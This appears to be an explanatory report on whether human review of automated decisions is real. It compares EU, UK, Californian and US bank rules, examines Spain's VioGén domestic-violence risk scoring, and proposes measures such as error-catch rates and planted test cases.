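A bank should separately calculate how often its officers follow unfavourable recommendations, because the rate for all recommendations can hide how rarely they overrule the unfavourable ones. Suppose a bank's system scores 1,000 applicants and recommends refusing 100 of them. The officers refuse 97 of those 100 and also 200 of the other 900, perhaps because of documents that the system did not have. They have followed 97 + 700 = 797 recommendations, or about 80%, which looks like independent judgement. But an applicant with a low score has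 only a 3% chance of a loan, and "in almost all cases" in the judgment referred to applicants like these.

A high rate of agreement with the system doesn't prove that officers aren't using their own judgment. If the system is right 98% of the time, a careful officer will agree with it about that often. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies, so the bank needs evidence of what its officers examined and of cases in which their examination changed the result. If it has none, it would be prudent to assume that Article 22 applies, identify which exception covers the decision, and offer applicants a proper human review on request.

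### What the AI Act asks of the seller and the user

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems even when a person decides every case, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies when no person has really decided. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring, safety components in critical infrastructure and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, an organisation can't avoid this category by adding a reviewer, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

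The Act splits the work between the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
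- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Under the Act, the point about automation bias applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, which includes advisory systems. The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

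One stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious enough risk. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system of the kind used for credit scoring or recruitment helps make a decision about them. A large company that breaches either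 article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A borrower may default two years after the decision. By then, a bank that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could no longer check whether its officers had been right to follow the score. Financial law often requires banks to keep records longer, but other deployers would have to choose to do so.

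### When these duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

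Systems already in use before those dates are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring system outside Articles 14 and 26 for years by leaving it as it is. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The same amendment softened a duty on staff training that applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, and now they have to take measures to support its development.

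Guidance on oversight has been slow to arrive. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, help a company work out whether its system is high-risk, but leave the requirements for such systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, to later guidelines. The July amendment requires those later guidelines to cover Article 26 as well. They will not be binding, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

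### Awareness of a bias

Until that happens, a provider has to work out for itself what it means to enable someone to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find this requirement odd in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the fullest legal analysis. As far as they know, EU law had never named a cognitive bias before, and the Act doesn't name any others, such as algorithm aversion.

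Their main objection is that awareness may not be enough. Providers may treat the duty as a requirement to notify, and print a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. A tired reviewer with too many files could read that paragraph, believe it and still approve the next wrong recommendation. Trials of general warnings have had mixed results, which supports the objection. Reducing the reviewer's workload might prevent more errors, even without raising awareness.

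Article 14 also places the duty concerning automation bias only on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer should at least share it, because the deployer controls workload, training and the consequences of disagreeing with the system, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that "competence, training and authority" includes dealing with the bias as far as the deployer can. They also argue that Article 14 requires measures that work, because oversight must be *effective*. Their reading is sensible, but a company facing a fine would reply that the text requires only awareness of the bias.

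Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, since anybody can make a mistake. An authority would need to review many decisions, or have an expert examine the working conditions and look for signs of bias, such as approvals logged a few seconds apart.

To identify automation bias, an outsider would need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from recruitment. A provider states that its software will select candidates from each group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's (0.30/0.40), which fails the test. A reviewer may still think the shortlist fair, because with so few candidates the only way to pass without dropping a man is to invite a fourth woman.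 If the reviewer lets the list stand, an outsider can't easily tell whether that was automation bias or a considered judgement.

A provider that fears liability for over-reliance could also cause under-reliance by designing its system to make reviewers doubt it, with frequent warnings that the output may be wrong. Reviewers would then reject some good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people it assesses. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk deliberately because they preferred human mistakes to a quiet transfer of power to machines. That would put legitimacy ahead of accuracy, though the Act contains no statement of this choice.

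### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act also relaxed the general prohibition, so organisations may now make significant automated decisions on most grounds if they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

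The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account. The new wording focuses on the person who makes the final decision, which may help a lender whose officers properly review each file. The reference to profiling weighs against the lender if a score effectively determines the decision.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what it expects of reviewers in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. It expects them to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the input data and take account of other factors. The ICO also expects organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they have genuinely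 assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO put this guidance under review when the Act became law, so the details may change.

California's test is the most concrete. The state's privacy agency finalised rules on *automated decision-making technology* in September 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. Such decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the person must:

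1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These rules do not apply to a business whose reviewer meets all three conditions. If the reviewer fails any of them, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. Instead of an opt-out, the business can often offer an appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision.

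An earlier draft of California's rules was broader, covering technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the CJEU's idea of a decision that draws strongly on a score. The final version dropped this, so a Californian company can give a score great weight as long as a qualified person analyses it along with the other information. The rules also don't apply to much of the data lenders use, because the underlying privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law.

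### What American bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors in the United States focus on whether a bank has people who can find errors in its model and get them corrected. For 15 years the main text was the Federal Reserve's supervisory letter SR 11-7, issued jointly in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes.

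SR 11-7 said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The European, British and Californian tests leave out incentives, which is a serious omission. An officer paid by the number of files completed has a reason to agree with the system, even if well trained and formally free to disagree. SR 11-7 called for challengers to be separate from the model's developers, and for pay and company culture to reward good criticism.

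It also treated overrides as evidence about the model. Banks were to record the reasons for them and check how the overridden cases turned out. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, suggested the model needed rebuilding. This is more useful than anything in the AI Act's two articles because it requires the bank to find out whether its staff or its model was right.

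On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text. The three agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and ask each bank to fit its controls to its size and the risk its models pose. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), an unofficial summary, lists effective independent challenge, clear accountability and documentation among the guidance's main themes, so the new guidance seems to keep the core of the old approach.

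The new text has less force than the one it replaced. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank can therefore ignore it without being in breach, although other laws on lending still apply. The supervisors also plan to request information on generative AI and AI agents, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

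### The tests side by side

All four tests of individual decisions require a reviewer to be competent and to have the authority to change the result. None sets a minimum time for each case, so the loan officer who has 96 seconds per application breaks no explicit limit. A court or regulator could still use the 96 seconds as evidence that nobody had considered all the relevant data.

| Rule | Competence | Information | Authority | Time | Records |
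|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | To change the decision | No minimum | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Necessary competence and training; awareness of automation bias | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | No minimum; "necessary support" could include it | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
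| UK Act of 2025, with the ICO's guidance | Enough to go against the recommendation | All input data, and other relevant factors | To go against the recommendation | No minimum | How often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why |
| California's rules (from January 2027) | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | To make or change the decision | No minimum | The test of human involvement names none |
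| US bank guidance of 2011 (replaced in 2026) | Technical knowledge of the model | The model's assumptions and limitations | Enough influence to get the model changed | No minimum | Reasons for overrides, and how they turned out |

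## Testing whether human review is real

Reviewers may approve whatever the system recommends even when they have training, authority and full access to the files. An organisation can only find out by measuring what they do. Spain's VioGén system shows why this matters and how easily people can measure the wrong thing.

### How VioGén scores a case

VioGén estimates the risk that a man who has attacked or threatened his partner or former partner will attack her again. Spain's Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. When a woman reports a man, an officer interviews her, checks the records and any witnesses, and marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The ministry's manual for officers, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), sorts the indicators into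 five groups:

| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| History of violence | 6 | Physical violence, forced sex, use of a weapon, escalation in the past six months |
| The aggressor | 17 | Extreme jealousy, harassment, criminal record, suicidal thoughts, age under 24 |
| The woman's vulnerability | 5 | Serious illness or disability, lack of support from family or friends |
| Children | 3 | Violence or threats against them, her fear for their safety |
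| Aggravating circumstances | 4 | She has recently told him she wants to leave, or thinks he could kill her |

The software gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights of those present and converts the total into one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The ministry has not disclosed the exact current formula, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the cut-offs for an earlier version. Totals in that version ran from 0 to about 68. A total above 9.4 counted as "low", above 21.9 as "medium", above 34.7 as "high" and above 45.3 as "extreme". The designers chose these cut-offs partly to match the number of women at each level to the police resources available, so a "low" rating reflected how much protection Spain could provide as well as how much danger the woman faced.

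The risk level determines how much protection a woman gets and how soon the police must reassess her case. At the extreme level, she gets police protection 24 hours a day, and the police must reassess her case within 72 hours. High-risk cases are due for reassessment within seven days, medium-risk cases every 30 days and low-risk cases every 60 days. Women with higher scores may also get patrols near their homes, and the police may track the man's movements. Those with the lowest scores get little more than follow-up calls.

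Officers can raise the score if they have information that justifies it, but they cannot lower it. Since 2019 a second scale, designed to predict killings, has also moved some cases to a higher level automatically.

Like Allegheny County's check on closing high-risk cases, the one-way rule guards against the more harmful mistake. But it also means every override creates work. Moving a woman from low to medium risk doubles how often the police must reassess her, while accepting the score adds no work. According to a police union quoted in a New York Times investigation, which The Star republished, in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

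A system's interface can discourage overrides, for example by letting staff accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a form and a supervisor's approval to reject it. An organisation can check for this by timing staff as they accept and then reject the same recommendation.

### The 95% figure

Officers reportedly keep VioGén's score about 95% of the time, which critics often cite as proof that the software makes the decision. Spanish officials gave the figure to the New York Times. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) both trace it to a 2014 study. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, credits it to Eticas, which took it from the same study. These reports do not independently confirm the figure, and the study predates both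 the 2019 questionnaire and the scale for predicting killings.

The figure also leaves out the judgement officers exercise before the score appears. An officer who is worried about a woman may mark a doubtful indicator as present, get a higher score and then accept it. Mistakes can also enter through the answers. A woman called Luz told the New York Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her risk as low because fear and shame kept her from telling the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her score rose to extreme. An officer reviewing one of the earlier scores with the same incomplete answers would have had little reason to change it.

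### The killings and the ministry's defence

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid, who lived near Madrid, reported her husband for beating her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the score, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. Neighbours who had heard her screams during the January attack told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them. A thorough review might have found evidence that the score was too low.

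A score can also influence people who were not at the interview. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

The ministry has counted 247 women killed since 2007 by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. It declined to disclose their scores, so the New York Times used judicial reports that gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed. Of these, 55 (56%) had been rated negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, or 22%, which wrongly treats every woman whose score is unknown as if she had been rated medium or higher.

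Most women in the system have low scores, so the 56% should be compared with their share of all cases. In the Eticas audit's figures, between 87% and 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels in each year from 2015 to 2021. If the scores were unrelated to danger, about the same share of the killings would have occurred at those levels. Roughly estimated, a woman rated medium or higher was at least five times as likely to be killed as one with a lower score. The two percentages don't cover exactly the same periods or cases, and the extra protection may have saved some of the women with higher scores. VioGén seems to detect danger, but more than half of the women killed in these cases were among those who received the least protection.

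The ministry says killings are too rare to predict accurately, and the figures support this. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed, or 30 in every 100,000. If a tool flagged 10,000 of those 100,000 women, including half of the 30, only one in 667 of the women it flagged would be among those later killed, and no police force could guard all 10,000 around the clock.

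The ministry also points out that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It credits VioGén with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. There was no comparable group of women without VioGén, so other changes in policing and the courts may explain part of the fall.

None of this shows whether officers recognise a score that is too low. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

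Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential audit in 2018, but the ministry did not accept. Eticas then audited the system from outside. It analysed 126 killings that followed a report to the police and interviewed 31 women who had been through the system. Over 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never been told their score.

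Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data. He also feared that an external audit could compromise the women's security. His first objection is partly valid, since 31 women found through a survivors' network may not be typical, and outsiders cannot calculate the system's accuracy without its data. But Eticas lacked the data because the ministry withheld it. A vetted auditor working on the ministry's own computers could address much of his security concern.

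The ministry reformed the system in 2025 with a new protocol (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which took effect on 30 June and includes alerts to judges and prosecutors about especially dangerous cases. According to the trade union CCOO, the protocol abolishes the "negligible" level and keeps the other four. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that police must also enter more information and that some women will receive personalised protection plans. Better information could correct some scores before an officer has to question them, but an acceptance rate cannot show whether officers catch the remaining mistakes.

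### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

The *acceptance rate* is the share of all recommendations that a decision-maker adopts. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 900 of them:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 890 | 855 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 | 95 |
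| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 5 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Final decisions that are correct | 93% | 86% |

Suppose a system is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each accept 95% of its recommendations and override the other 50. Reviewer A corrects 40 mistakes and adds 10, which raises accuracy to 93%. Reviewer B corrects five and adds 45, which lowers it to 86%, so the organisation would do better without B. At this acceptance rate, the final accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if all 50 overrides were mistakes, to 95%, if all 50 were right.

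Setting a target for the acceptance rate would not help either. A perfect reviewer would accept exactly 90% of these recommendations, but so would a reviewer who overrode some right ones and accepted an equal number of wrong ones. A very high rate is a good reason to investigate, especially when the system is known to make many mistakes, but it does not show whether the review is real.

### Measures that tell the reviewers apart

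Four measures give a much better picture:

- The *share of errors caught* is the number of wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects, divided by all the wrong ones. It is 40% for A and 5% for B.
- The *share of good advice overridden* is the number of right recommendations the reviewer replaces, divided by all the right ones. It is 1.1% for A and 5% for B.
- *Change of mind* is how often a reviewer who first disagreed with the system switches to its answer. It requires a record of the reviewer's answer before the advice appeared.
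- *Time per case* runs from opening the file to making the decision.

The first two rates should be read together. B overrides 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, as would happen if B chose which cases to override at random. A is 36 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The break-even rule then determines whether A's review is worthwhile.

Measuring change of mind helps explain a reviewer's catch rate. Reviewer A caught 40 of 100 errors. A's first answer may have been right in 70 of the 100 cases, and A gave up 30 of those right answers after seeing the advice. That would mean A knows the work but defers too much, and a course on automation bias would help. Or A's first answer may have been right in only 40 cases, and A kept them all. Then A resists bad advice well but needs to know more about the work, and the course would not help.

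Switching is not a fault in itself, so an organisation should calculate it separately for right and wrong advice.

The time spent on a file can rule out a real review but cannot confirm one. Nobody can read a 20-page file in four seconds, but a reviewer may leave a file open for ten minutes while on the telephone. An average can hide rushed approvals, since six minutes per case over 80 cases could come from 70 approvals of ten seconds each and ten cases of about 47 minutes. It is more useful to report the share of decisions made in less time than an experienced person needs to read the file.

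The ministry could use VioGén's existing records, which cover more than seven million assessments, to compare women who had the same automatic score but whose score an officer either raised or left unchanged. If the women with raised scores suffered more repeat attacks despite receiving more protection, the officers had probably recognised a real danger. If they suffered fewer, the result would be ambiguous, because the protection may have worked or the officers may have raised the wrong scores.

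### The measures applied to clinicians

In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues applied a larger set of such measures to four medical experiments. They report 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the four samples they describe add up to 314 people. In each experiment, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Three of the four AI systems were simulations with a fixed accuracy of 70% or 80%.

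The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so every decision falls into one of eight patterns. For example, a clinician who starts right, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong shows automation bias. One who starts wrong, receives right advice and stays wrong shows what Campagner and colleagues call *self-anchoring*, because the clinician's own first answer acts as the anchor.

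The table gives some of the results. The fourth row is a calculation from the published figures and the accuracy of each AI system.

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Agreements in which both were wrong | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| AI errors repeated in the final answer | about 45% | about 13% | about 71% | about 32% |
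| Answers changed after the advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |

The endoscopy and ECG groups agreed with the AI about equally often, but the ECG group repeated a far larger share of the AI's errors. The ECG group found the task hard, and only 56% of its first answers were correct, so its clinicians would probably have made many of the same mistakes anyway.

The X-ray and MRI groups also had similar agreement rates, but the orthopaedists reading X-rays changed their answers four times as often as the radiologists reading MRI scans. The radiologists' final answers were no closer to the AI's than their first answers had been, so most of their agreement came from reaching the same conclusion independently. Someone who saw only the 71% agreement rate might have wrongly concluded that they were following the AI.

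The radiologists had the opposite problem. Their odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times their odds of adopting the advice. In all four experiments, clinicians who started with a right answer and saw wrong advice kept their answer more often than not.

Some of the framework's more elaborate measures are harder to trust. According to one, 19 AI-supported decisions would prevent one error in the MRI task. But the paper's figures imply that accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from 79% to 80%, or roughly one error prevented in 100 decisions. Another measure, "appropriate reliance", does not count clinicians who were right, saw correct advice and remained equally confident. Simple counts of errors caught and good advice overridden are easier to check and easier for a manager to explain to the staff being measured.

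The experiments used online questionnaires and old cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The X-ray results come from only seven people reading 12 images each. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the measures but do not show how often clinicians catch errors in a hospital.

### Planting errors

Calculating these measures requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and ordinary work often does not reveal this. A bank finds out when a borrower it approved defaults, but never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. To get around this, an organisation can plant errors by giving reviewers some cases with recommendations it knows are wrong. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them.

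#### Choosing the cases

The best source of test errors is the system's own past mistakes, because invented ones may be too obvious. The selection should include the most harmful and most common kinds of mistake, and errors in both directions, such as scores that are too high and too low. Two specialists should read each file separately, without seeing the recommendation, and agree on the right answer. It is unfair to expect a reviewer to find an error that the specialists could not find from the file.

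The test also needs cases in which the recommendation looks odd but is right. Without them, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual.

#### Keeping the test blind

Planted cases should arrive in the normal queue, in the normal format and at the normal times. Neither the reviewers nor their immediate supervisors should know which cases are planted. The organisation may tell staff that it runs such tests, but should not say when.

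Planted errors should also be rare. If a team handles 300 cases a day, planting three a day produces 60 in 20 working days. Even this can distort the result when real errors are very uncommon. If the system is normally wrong once in 1,000 cases, planting one error in every 100 makes errors about 11 times as common, and people who meet more errors check more carefully. Reviewers may then catch a larger share of errors during the test than they would in ordinary work. This problem is smaller if the test runs permanently, because the extra alertness becomes part of ordinary work.

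#### Preventing harm

No real person's treatment, loan or safety should depend on a planted case. The file should be fictitious or come from a closed case with the identifying details removed, and the software should stop the decision before anyone acts on it. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted cases, check each day that none has been acted on, and remove them from the organisation's statistics and from any data used to retrain the system. Reviewers should learn the right answer soon after deciding each case.

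For VioGén, this rules out changing the score of a woman who has just asked for help. Even a fictitious case in the live queue could take an officer's time from a real one. The police could instead use reconstructed files during paid training, although officers would then know they were being tested and would probably do better than usual. A file also tests only the review of a score. Testing the interview, where officers obtain or miss much of the information, would need an actor to play the woman.

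#### Reading the result

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 60 planted errors. The catch rate is 24/60 = 40%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 28% and 52%. The margin is wider if a few reviewers handled most of the cases or if the cases closely resembled one another. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

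Sixty cases are enough for a rough judgement about a team but not about its members. If 12 reviewers each saw five planted errors and each had a true catch rate of 40%, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of them missed all five. A manager who disciplined that person would be punishing bad luck, and the others would learn to look for planted cases instead of real mistakes.

### Acting on the result

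The right response depends on why reviewers missed the errors, so the test should record first answers and times as well as final decisions.

| What the test finds | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' first answers are wrong, before they see any advice | They do not know enough about these cases | Retrain them on old cases with known answers |
| Their first answers are right, but they switch to the wrong advice | The screen or the procedure encourages them to defer | Redesign it: show the evidence first and make rejecting as easy as accepting |
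| They miss more errors when the queue is long, or decide faster than anyone could read the file | They have too many cases | Reduce the caseload, or send them only the cases that most need a person |
| After these changes, they still override wrong advice no more often than right advice | Their review adds no judgement | Stop claiming that a person controls the decision |

A catch rate of 40% does not fit any single row of the table. The review may still pass the break-even rule, but reviewers miss six in ten wrong recommendations.

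The last response is the hardest because the organisation must admit that the system is making the decisions. It can then treat them as automated, with the legal duties that follow, and offer people a proper appeal. If the decisions are too serious for that, it should have specialists decide without seeing the score, or stop using the system. Keeping a reviewer whose overrides are no better than chance would create another moral crumple zone, in which the reviewer takes the blame for the system's errors.

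After any change, the organisation should test again with new cases, using enough of them to detect an improvement. If the team catches 33 of the next 60 planted errors, its catch rate has risen from 40% to 55%, but the margin of error on that difference is about 18 points, so the rise could be chance. The organisation would need about 170 planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.
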